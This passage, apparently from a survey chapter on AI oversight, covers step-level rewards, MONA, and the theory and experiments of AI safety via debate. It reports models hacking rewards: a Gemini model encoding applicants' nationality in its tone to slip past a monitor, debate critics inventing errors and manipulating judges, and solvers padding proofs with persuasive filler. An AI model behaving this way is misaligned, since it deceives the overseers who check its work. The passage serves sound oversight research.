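A rule that compares final answers can't train a model to write proofs, because a proof has no final number to compare. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on final answers still often wrote invalid proofs and accepted proofs with obvious flaws. So DeepSeek went back to judging the reasoning, this time with a verifier that read a whole proof, listed any problems and gave a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Nobody had to define a step, which had been one of the difficulties with R1.

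The verifier's reward for each training proof was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ was its score and s was the score mathematicians had given. A verifier could therefore earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score, even if it invented the flaws it listed. To prevent this, the researchers trained another checker to judge whether the listed problems were real and justified the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by this checker's rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. But the ratings came from the same checker that the verifier was trained to satisfy, so some of the increase may come from errors that the checker misses.

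The verifier then supplied the reward for a model that wrote proofs. This model also had to assess its own proof, and it received a higher reward for reporting a flaw than for hiding it. As the proofs became harder to judge, the system began to label them itself. It produced several verifier reports on each proof and used a majority vote among further checks to decide whether a reported flaw was real. In the last two rounds of training, these labels replaced all human labels.

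Better evidence comes from human experts, who graded the final proofs. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a North American university competition in which the best human score was 90. Each fully correct proof had passed 64 checks. Those checks all came from one model, so they were much weaker evidence than 64 independent checks, but they were reliable enough for contest mathematics.

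In 2026 researchers found cheaper ways to train judges of individual steps. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, a model reads a solution, marks each step right or wrong, and predicts whether the final answer is correct. Only the prediction earns a reward, but the model learns to check the steps because doing so helps it predict, much as Uesato's outcome reward models did. With only 3,200 labelled solutions, a small model scored 85.2 out of 100 on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical reasoning. It beat every other trained step judge in the comparison, as well as GPT-5.4-Instruct and Claude-4.7-Opus, but not OpenAI's o1-mini. *LeanPRM* takes its step labels from Lean and uses them to train a judge that reads ordinary written proofs. These labels are cheaper than an expert's and depend less on a model's judgment.

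Outcome rewards are now enough for many tasks with a known answer or a reliable test. They work especially well for proofs in Lean, which accepts a proof only if every step is valid, so rewarding the result also rewards sound reasoning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that step rewards give more detail than outcome rewards, which don't show which step caused a failure, but take more resources and are easier to game if badly specified. Judging the reasoning is still necessary when the result can't be tested reliably, as with a written proof or the safety report, and when people need the reasoning itself, as in teaching. It is also useful when a system's early actions can corrupt a later test.

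### Rewarding a forecast

Step rewards alone don't prevent such corruption. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training gives an action credit for the rewards that come after it, so a model can learn an early step that makes a later one easier to cheat on. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking. Their method, developed at Google DeepMind, removes the incentive by cutting off credit for later rewards. If rₜ is the immediate reward for action t, ordinary training maximises the expected value of

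rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …,

where γ, at most 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA instead maximises

rₜ + aₜ,

where aₜ is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be. The model can still learn long-term plans, but only from the overseer's foresight. Ought's business adviser would learn in the same way.

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote invented loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The model then accepted or rejected each loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that the rewarded decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and nationality every time. A model could therefore score higher by conveying the nationality in its rewrite without the monitor detecting it.

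With ordinary training, the model learned to do this through its tone. Two applications, each with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, differed only in that one applicant was Welsh and the other English. In its summaries, the model praised the Welsh applicant's "very low debt-to-income ratio" but warned that the English applicant had very little disposable income. The monitor almost never objected. When the researchers changed only the nationalities, the model's score fell sharply, which showed that its decisions depended on nationality.

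With MONA, the model received the same rewards, but the rewriting step got no credit for the loan decision. This prevented the hidden signal without anyone having to detect it. The model reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality, and changing the nationalities made no difference.

The researchers also tried replacing the forecast with a trial run, in which a fixed copy of the model completed the task and its result became the reward for the rewriting step. The model again learned to hide a signal of nationality in its tone, because the copy responded to that signal. So the overseer has to judge whether an action looks good without seeing what it leads to. This rules out step labels like Math-Shepherd's, which are based on the results of continuing from each step.

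The drawback is that the model can't learn a good plan whose value the overseer doesn't foresee. In a 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that top players first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think AlphaGo would probably never have learned that move under MONA. A model trained with MONA will almost always earn less measured reward than one trained the ordinary way. In the loan task, nothing of value was lost because the extra reward came from using nationality, but where the measure is accurate, lower reward means worse performance. The researchers didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because people could still detect and correct most of those systems' reward hacking.

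### What a step judge can miss

MONA doesn't help when a single action can fool the overseer. A model can flatter a user in one reply, or write code that returns the answers a test expects. The model also still has an incentive to make an action look more useful than it is. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise using steps no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. Nobody knows how small those steps must be for a system much more capable than its overseer.

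A learned judge has blind spots of its own. The reward model that accepted the wrong count of coloured balls did little harm while it was only used to choose among solutions. If developers had used it for training, the model would have learned to make the same mistake. Any judge of written steps also sees only what the model writes, which may not be what determined its answer.

Steps that each seem reasonable can also add up to a bad plan. Suppose the business adviser recommends selling the company's warehouse and renting a smaller one, which raises cash. It then recommends keeping less stock, which suits the smaller building, and buying everything from one supplier, which earns a discount. A careful supervisor might approve each recommendation. But if the supplier shuts down for a month, the company has nothing to sell. The supervisor could prevent this by considering how each recommendation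 fits with the earlier ones, but that means judging the whole plan, which is much harder than judging one step.

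## Debate in theory: when the honest side can win

A rival AI system could point out that the business adviser's plan depends on a single supplier, and the supervisor would need to consider only that weakness instead of the whole plan. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game that gives the rival a reason to point out such weaknesses.

Two AI systems, which papers on debate usually call Alice and Bob, each answer a question. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most useful true information. Developers train both systems to win. Alice and Bob may give the same answer, so the rules never force either to defend something false.

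The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues regard this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. Theorems can establish it only for idealised debaters and judges, so much depends on the theorems' assumptions.

### Following one line of argument

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice can't answer that, Bob wins. The judge hears nothing about beaches or the weather, because the debaters argue only about the point that could still change the result. The complete case for Bali is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and the debate follows one branch. If both debaters are good enough, that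 branch is evidence about the whole tree, just as one game between two strong Go players is evidence about which of them chose the better opening.

The same method can settle questions whose answers would take far too long to check in full. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a billion. She also has to state how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes her figure for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half is wrong too. Bob picks that half, Alice divides it again, and after about 30 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to do simple arithmetic and check whether that number is prime.

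Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them, to work out which problems debate could settle. They replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If this judge can only check an answer that one AI system proposes, it can handle the problems in a class called NP, such as Sudoku, where a finished grid is easy to check. Each extra round of objection and reply extends the range. With a polynomial number of rounds, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes counting primes and finding perfect play in Go games of limited length.

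The proof assumes that Alice and Bob play perfectly, which may take unlimited computation. In the prime-counting debate, for example, Bob has to know which half Alice got wrong. Irving and colleagues called the theorem an analogy and listed reasons why real debates might fail. People tend to accept arguments for things they already believe. Many judgements depend on weighing several lines of evidence, while a debate explores only one. And when a question involves chance, Alice could describe a chain of events in which every step is plausible but the whole chain is extremely unlikely.

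### Errors that neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described a more basic problem for debaters with limited computing power. It used the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Bob argues, correctly, that the number has prime factors smaller than itself. He relies on a test that can show a number isn't prime without finding its factors. Alice disagrees and makes two claims, that the number has no such factor below some value X and that it has none above X.

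Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he doesn't know which. If he could always tell, he could keep narrowing the range until he found a factor, and no publicly known method can do that for a number this large in a feasible time. If he guesses, Alice can divide the range he picks in the same way. Almost every claim that the judge might check is true, so Alice nearly always appears to be right. She can also make the same complaint about Bob's proof, saying that it must contain an error somewhere, although she can't say where. Alice's case is an obfuscated argument, a false argument whose error neither debater can feasibly locate.

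Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would defeat a debate. Bob might convince the judge that an error in his proof would be easy to find, while a factor of RSA-2048 would be hard to find. Failing to find an error would then be evidence for his proof, but failing to find a factor would not be evidence for Alice's argument. They worried more about what had happened when people debated physics questions, such as problems about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string, in front of judges who knew less physics.

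In these debates, dishonest debaters used several tricks that better rules could counter. One was to make an ambiguous statement and later change what it meant. Cross-examination countered this by letting the opponent question one of the debater's teammates, who had seen the debate only up to that statement. With AI debaters, a saved copy of the system could replace the teammate.

No rule countered obfuscated arguments. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could construct one for every physics question they studied, and the judge could not distinguish it from an honest argument. Honest arguments were also long, and a single error could ruin them. Two already had around 30 steps each with less than half written out. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single step. This is evidence that the problem arises outside cryptography,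 but it comes from the researchers' own exploration of one subject. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in the obfuscated arguments.

Part of the difficulty is that experts often know more than they can prove to a layperson. A physicist may trust an approach because it has worked many times. To defend the answer in a debate, the physicist may have to build a much longer argument from simple steps, and may be no better than anyone else at finding an error in such an argument.

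Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge should trust a large argument only if it is still small enough for a random search to find an error, or robust enough to be right unless it contains many errors. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the problems whose answers a judge can trust shrink from the class PSPACE to MA, which contains problems whose answers have a written proof that can be checked in polynomial time.

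### Writing everything down

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoided the problem by making Alice write out her whole argument. In their example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn, and Alice reviews the published studies.

1. Alice records every step of the review, including her reason for accepting or rejecting each study.
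2. Bob points to one step that he thinks is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step. Alice wins if it is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

Bob can find any error because every step is simple enough for him to check. Both debaters need only slightly more computation than the review itself, and an honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computation. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the review. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the method as a kind of process supervision in which the debaters decide which step a person looks at.

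People may disagree about whether a study has a clear flaw, so in a more realistic version of the protocol, Alice predicts what share of raters would call it flawed, say three quarters. If Bob objects, raters vote, and Alice loses if her figure is too far off. When the argument depends on an uncertain step, Alice and Bob generate a random number together to decide how that step turns out. This prevents Alice from choosing a convenient outcome at each uncertain step, which was one of the worries from 2018.

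Small errors in Alice's predictions could still add up over thousands of steps. The theorem therefore includes a number K, which measures how sensitive the conclusion is. If the chance of a "yes" from the raters changes by at most ε on every question, the chance of a final "yes" changes by less than Kε. The number of human judgements grows with K², so the method saves a lot of work only when K is small.

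A fixed number of judgements can still be large. With K = 1, the paper's formula requires about 20 million ratings of a single disputed step. The theorem concerns how the number grows as tasks get longer, and a practical version might need far fewer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved a version of the theorem in Lean, so the remaining doubts are mainly about its assumptions. One assumption is that the raters' collective judgement is the standard of truth, and the paper leaves open what happens when raters are systematically wrong on some questions.

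A later paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), works out how little of a transcript the judge has to read. Suppose a computation consists of a million simple logical operations. Alice writes down the result of each one, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. The judge reads 23 bits, or yes-or-no signals. Twenty of them identify the disputed operation among the million, and the other three give its result and its two inputs.

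The paper proves that, for essentially all the problems debate can settle, the number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. For an input of a million bits, this is around 20 bits. No debate can do much better if the answer depends on the whole input, even if the judge chooses at random what to read. But the result assumes debaters with unlimited computation, so it doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. It also counts bits in a formal computation, where checking one operation is trivial. Deciding whether a study of caffeine has a clear flaw would take much longer.

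### Why the full argument may be too long

Alice still has to write the transcript, and that may be impossible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post about doubly-efficient debate, considers AI systems that have learned efficient shortcuts that people can't follow. Suppose Alice solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and justifying each step to a person would take another 1,000, so the full argument would have a million steps. If Alice wrote out only her own 1,000 steps and then expanded the one Bob challenged, she would need 2,000.

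This works only if Bob knows which step to challenge, so obfuscated arguments become possible again. The post discusses a partial remedy. In the factoring example, Bob could multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice where the product's factors lie. If the copy can't answer, the judge has reason to doubt that Alice knows where RSA-2048 has no factors. But Bob has to be able to create problems that he can answer and that Alice can't tell from the real ones. The post gives a cryptographic example in which creating such problems is infeasible, so the remedy doesn't work in general.

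### Making Alice find the mistake

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026; first published in 2025) describes a debate in which Bob no longer has to find the error in Alice's argument. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim, and human judgement decides the last round. Alice gains only if she is right about the direction of an error in Bob's estimates, and she gains more when the error is larger.

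Alice now gains little from an error that nobody can find. Suppose exactly one of her ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably choose a true one, so his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the error the same way in the next round, his estimate will probably be off by no more than one point.

The theorem guarantees that Bob can find estimates Alice can't, on average, distinguish from the truth. The proof constructs them by playing Alice against herself repeatedly and correcting any estimates she could exploit. Bob's work remains comparable to Alice's as the problem grows, but the bound on his work includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims at each split. For ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion, so Alice can split a claim into only a few pieces at a time.

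An honest Alice also has to be able to win. The rewards grow from round to round, so if Bob gives false estimates, she can recover her losses when human judgement eventually contradicts him. But Bob can defeat a fragile argument by expressing slight doubt about every part of it, and the judge can't tell whether his doubts are justified. The protocol therefore rejects fragile arguments even when they are correct.

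### When is an argument too fragile?

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates fragility with an AI system that does social science research. The system claims that a statistical assumption is justified, and the judge will accept the claim if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it.

Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them, or two thirds, qualify. If there is no majority, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 must be false examples. Bob doesn't need to know which ones. If he picks one of the 66 at random, he has a chance of at least about 26% of catching a false one, and checking a few papers will probably expose Alice. If she says that only 50 papers qualify, a single false example is enough to make her conclusion wrong, so Bob has to check all 50 to be sure.

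| Papers that Alice counts, out of 99 | Fewest false ones if there is no majority | Chance that one random check finds a false one | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | at least 2% | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | at least 11% | 9.2 |
| 66 | 17 | at least 26% | 3.9 |
| 80 | 31 | at least 39% | 2.6 |

The last column is one divided by the chance in the previous column, and it also measures stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. With 66 papers and a 5% risk of error in each, the conclusion has at most about a 19% chance of being wrong.

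This is a worst case because it allows the errors to occur together, as they might if many of the papers used the same faulty data. If the errors were independent, the risk would be tiny. So a stable argument can withstand some common-cause error, whereas the jury calculations assumed independent errors. An argument in which every step must be correct is much less stable, and its ρ equals the number of steps. A 100-step mathematical proof has a ρ of 100, even if every step is easy to check.

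The first preprint on prover-estimator debate had an error in its main theorem, which came from its definition of stability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge the error in a footnote to the July 2026 version. The original definition used conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that a subclaim is true given the answers to others. The corrected one uses the probability of each subclaim on its own. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error and are now co-authors. Checking the verdicts of debates might never have exposed it, because the protocol is meant for questions whose answers nobody can check.

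### Checking at random

Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen then designed a simpler protocol for the same kind of argument, with an agreed limit on ρ.

1. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which of them are true.
2. Bob calculates ρ for this split. If it is above the limit, Alice loses at once.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, more often choosing those that matter more to the conclusion, and Alice has to defend her answer to it in the same way.
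4. After d levels of splitting, a person judges the last subclaim.

If Alice's original answer is wrong, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance at each level of picking a subclaim that she has also answered wrongly. Over d levels, one run catches her with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, so catching her reliably takes on the order of ρᵈ runs.

Suppose there are three levels and each claim splits into 99 subclaims. Checking everything would mean judging 970,299 claims at the bottom level. If ρ is 4 at each level, one run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a wrong answer, and about 190 runs raise this to 95%. If ρ is 50, the same confidence takes about 370,000 runs. With ten levels, the chance per run could be as low as about one in a million, even if ρ is 4.

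Bob only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, without solving them himself. An honest Alice, however, needs to know the right answer to every subclaim that could come up and find a stable way to split each one.

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do fundamentally better. Suppose the best available way of splitting a claim has a sensitivity of ρ at every level. Any method that gets information about human judgement only by asking questions then needs at least 0.9 × ρᵈ questions to be right 95% of the time, even if an honest Bob helps the judge and both can see the entire tree of subclaims. In the three-level example with a ρ of 4, that is at least 58 questions.

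This lower bound treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that we can see its answers but not how it reaches them. Computer scientists have much stronger methods for checking computations whose code they can read, but nobody can read the code of human judgement. An assumption weaker than having the code might still help. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) presents a method with one AI system and no opponent. According to Li and colleagues, it works if the result would survive errors in a small share of the human judgements, or if those judgements follow a simple algebraic pattern.

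### What the guarantees promise

The two protocols for stable arguments give different kinds of guarantee. In prover-estimator debate, honesty is Alice's best policy in a Stackelberg equilibrium, where one player commits to a strategy and the other then responds to it. Bob has a winning reply to any dishonest strategy Alice chooses, but that reply may depend on her strategy in a complicated way. If Alice changes her strategy during training, Bob may have to learn a new reply.

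In Li and colleagues' protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other does. Bob can follow the same sampling rule against every possible Alice. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. That would be useful because Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, found that the incentives in prover-estimator games did not reliably produce the intended behaviour in training.

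The new guarantee also applies to each question separately, while the older one holds only on average over many questions. An average can hide failures on a small group of important questions. The older guarantee also requires almost all the questions to be suitable. With a ρ of 4 and five levels, the prover-estimator theorem guarantees that more than 95% of Alice's answers will be right, but only if her argument is unstable on no more than about 2.4 questions in a million and subclaims she can't answer are equally rare. Training might succeed under weaker conditions, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

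### How much of the problem remains

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented their protocol in an online post, *Prover-Estimator Debate*. Beth Barnes, who with Christiano had led the human debates, replied that she was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. A judge can always avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. It is harder to accept honest arguments that look similar, and prover-estimator debate does this only if the honest arguments are stable.

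Barnes thought the problem might be rare in practice, for example if honest debaters can usually find a short and stable argument for what they know. The honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Another possibility is a protocol that can recognise when the debaters would easily find an error if there were one, as with Bob's proof that RSA-2048 has factors. But she expected some knowledge to remain out of reach. A model might learn to translate well between two languages without seeing any translated text, yet have no argument for its translations that a person could follow.

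The later lower bound strengthens her objection. If every argument for a true answer is long and fragile, better debate rules can't make the answer easy to check as long as human judgement remains a black box. Nobody has shown how often AI systems will face such questions. Arguments in science and law often combine many pieces of uncertain evidence, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect a small ρ to be common there. However, the pieces have to provide real support for the conclusion. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum post by someone who doesn't work on debate, discusses a method from the 2025 preprint that uses a majority vote to make arguments stable. The method assumed that the pieces of evidence were independent, and the preprint acknowledged that questions to the human judge could not verify this.

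Even a stable argument can depend on a judgement that people get wrong. Suppose the safety report's conclusion requires that most of its experiments support it and that results from artificial tests carry over to real use. If Alice says that two thirds of the experiments support it, the extra assumption raises ρ only from about 4 to about 5. Bob will pick that assumption in about one run in five, so the debate will reach the right issue quickly. If the debaters can't break the assumption down further, a person has to decide whether it is true, and the theorem treats that person's answer as correct.

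## Debate in practice: what the experiments found

Experiments can test how often human or AI judges reach the right verdict in a debate, and whether training a model on those verdicts makes it more accurate. The usual baseline is consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it.

Between 2022 and 2024, most researchers tested debate on questions about a text that only the debaters could read. In the design described in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the debaters know a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and can show the judge verified quotations from it. Debate is compared with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so guessing is right 50% of the time with either method. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates of one or two turns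 didn't help people answer such questions. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate beat consultancy when people argued both sides, but not when GPT-4 did. Khan and colleagues (2024) found gains with stronger AI debaters, especially persuasive ones. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports the first case in which training a model to win debates made judges more accurate. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, results were mixed, and Google DeepMind researchers reported in 2024 that debate didn't consistently beat a judge who answered alone. Those mixed results are more relevant to the reviewer of the safety report, who already has the text.

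### Training a model against a weaker judge

Most of those studies asked whether debate improves a single verdict. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied what happens when a model trains on such verdicts for a long time. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge replaces human raters. The Google DeepMind team trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics. The judge, a smaller model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed the same throughout and could solve about 67% of the test problems itself. The model in training started out slightly less accurate than the judge but soon overtook it.

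The researchers compared three sources of reward.

1. In the baseline, Alice writes a solution and the judge votes eight times on whether her final answer is right. Her reward, r, is the share of votes in her favour.
2. In debate, Bob writes a short critique of the solution, and the judge reads both before voting. Alice receives r and Bob receives 1 − r. The same model learns both roles.
3. With an answer key, Alice receives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which gives a rough ceiling for the other two.

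| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key, but the gain was only two percentage points, based on three training runs without Bob and four with him. The difference was larger after accuracy peaked. In the baseline, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, which is reward hacking, but with debate her accuracy stayed near its peak. That stability is useful because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so don't know when to stop training.

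The judge also stayed reliable for much longer. Kenton and colleagues measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when the verdicts have no connection with the truth. If TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong solutions that the judge approves, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right solutions that it rejects, the coefficient is

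(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

A bad judge can still have high accuracy. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge approves everything except one wrong solution. Its accuracy is 76%, but its coefficient is only 0.17. In the baseline, the coefficient fell steadily as Alice learned to fill her solutions with persuasive remarks unrelated to the mathematics. By 30% of the way through training, one such habit appeared in about 90% of her solutions. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Alice didn't develop these habits in debate, though she still took shortcuts.

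Kenton and colleagues also tried to help the judge without using a critic. Showing it two solutions at once made reward hacking start sooner. Asking Alice to write short numbered steps, which should be easier to check, lowered her peak accuracy and eventually led to worse hacking than the plain baseline.

### Keeping the critic in check

Debate worked only when the length of Bob's critiques was limited. Without a limit, Bob wrote more and more and won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for longer arguments, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this, but they may leave Bob too little room to explain a subtle error.

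Even with a limit, Bob wasn't honest. In most runs his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but he earned nothing by conceding, so he learned to attack them anyway. He pointed out real gaps in Alice's reasoning, but he also raised trivial objections in emphatic language. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a shorter post about the same experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say they can tolerate some of this because developers keep only Alice's first answer after training, so Bob can act like a lawyer who argues one side whatever the facts. Still, they consider his attempts to manipulate the judge perhaps the most pressing limitation.

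Another team ran a similar experiment at about the same time, and its critics did exploit the judge. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the judge became less reliable because the critic learned to make spurious objections that the judge accepted. That team used a less capable model on easier problems, most of which the model could already solve, so the critic may have had few real errors to find. Kenton and colleagues think the team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens because the model could already solve most of the problems. The Google DeepMind model had harder problems, so Alice still had mathematics to learn and Bob had real mistakes to point out. But without word limits, Kenton and colleagues' own critics exploited the judge in much the same way, and the researchers expect this to be the default result of debate training unless developers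 restrict the players.

They also tested a much weaker judge by switching off its private reasoning and keeping its replies under 50 words. Its verdicts deteriorated fastest with no critic, more slowly with Bob, and most slowly when Alice could also answer Bob's critique. With that extra reply, Alice was nearly as accurate as she had been with the ordinary judge and Bob alone. The transcripts were less encouraging, because Bob often invented errors and Alice responded with more forceful rhetoric.

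In another test, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. Alice soon learned to ignore the instruction during training and reached about the same peak accuracy as before. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test, because overcoming an instruction may be much easier than removing a harmful aim that a model has learned.

### When a critic helps with a single verdict

A critic can also help a judge when nobody is training the debaters. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A proposer writes a solution, a critic decides whether to agree with it, and a weaker model judges whether it is right. Nobody has to defend a position they think is false. In the version of consultancy used for comparison, the proposer argues for its own solution and there is no critic. In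 June 2026 the same researchers added mathematics problems in *When does debate help a weak judge?*

The judges' metric was macro-F1, which averages a score for recognising right solutions and a score for recognising wrong ones. If 61% of solutions are right, a judge that approves everything is 61% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

| Task | Debater and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
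|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
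| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

Debate clearly beat consultancy for five of the eight combinations. In one of the five, the gpt-oss pair on mathematics, the judge did as well reading only the solution as it did with debate, so debate's advantage there seems to come from avoiding the harm done by one-sided argument.

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped on code and logic when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. When the gpt-oss judge reached a correct verdict in consultancy, it had checked the solution itself in 67% to 82% of cases, depending on the format. When it reached a correct verdict with a critic present, it had done so in only 16% to 31%. When debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions.

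But even the better judges may have been deferring to the critic. On one measure, the larger Qwen pair's judge scored 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Part of the drop is probably due to harder questions, since those are the ones critics get wrong. Still, the researchers suspect the judge is mostly "rubber stamping" the critic's opinion. A commenter objected that a critic who is free to agree is more like an assistant grader than an adversary, so the experiment doesn't test whether judges can resist a determined liar.

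Further rounds of argument made almost no difference. Where debate helped, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first statement reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases.

These experiments did not test what happens when debaters adapt to the judge. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, approximated this without training by generating many arguments and selecting the ones that worked best on a weaker judge. For each question, it produced 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A policy that draws n solutions at random and keeps the one the judge likes best will choose the solution ranked r from the bottom of the 50 with probability (r/50)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/50)ⁿ. With n = 10, it chooses the judge's favourite of all 50 about 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a single random draw.

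On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's preference made them less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this, but selecting the most damaging critiques added almost nothing over ordinary ones. The benefit from an ordinary critic seems to conflict with preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, in which a critic that didn't learn alongside Alice was no better than none. One possible explanation is that an ordinary critic is enough until the solver learns to get past it, which takes more pressure than choosing among 50 solutions. Arcadia Alignment used only 28 questions in its main tests and couldn't rule out a small benefit from better critiques.

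### People and models as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate can change mistaken beliefs. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the true statement and another for the false one, with three turns of up to 100 words each. The five experiments had 507 participants, about half of whom began with a false general belief about the subject.

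In the experiment where each person judged one debate, the share of correct answers rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, which uses a single adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement with debate is statistically significant, but it is a rise from only 38 to 53 people out of 92, and 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Chance could easily produce the nine-point difference between the final figures for debate and consultancy in groups of this size. The result is therefore evidence that debate can correct people, but weaker evidence that it does so better than consultancy.

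In the debate experiments combined, people were right 61% of the time after the debate, but those who reported a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right 74% of the time. An overseer could therefore act on confident verdicts and refer the rest to someone else.

Results for AI judges varied. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be due to chance. Many of these judges probably knew the facts from training, which left little for a debate to add. When Carro and colleagues instructed judges to start from a true or false belief, debate made Claude Sonnet 4 more likely to keep the belief it started with.

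### Juries of debate judges

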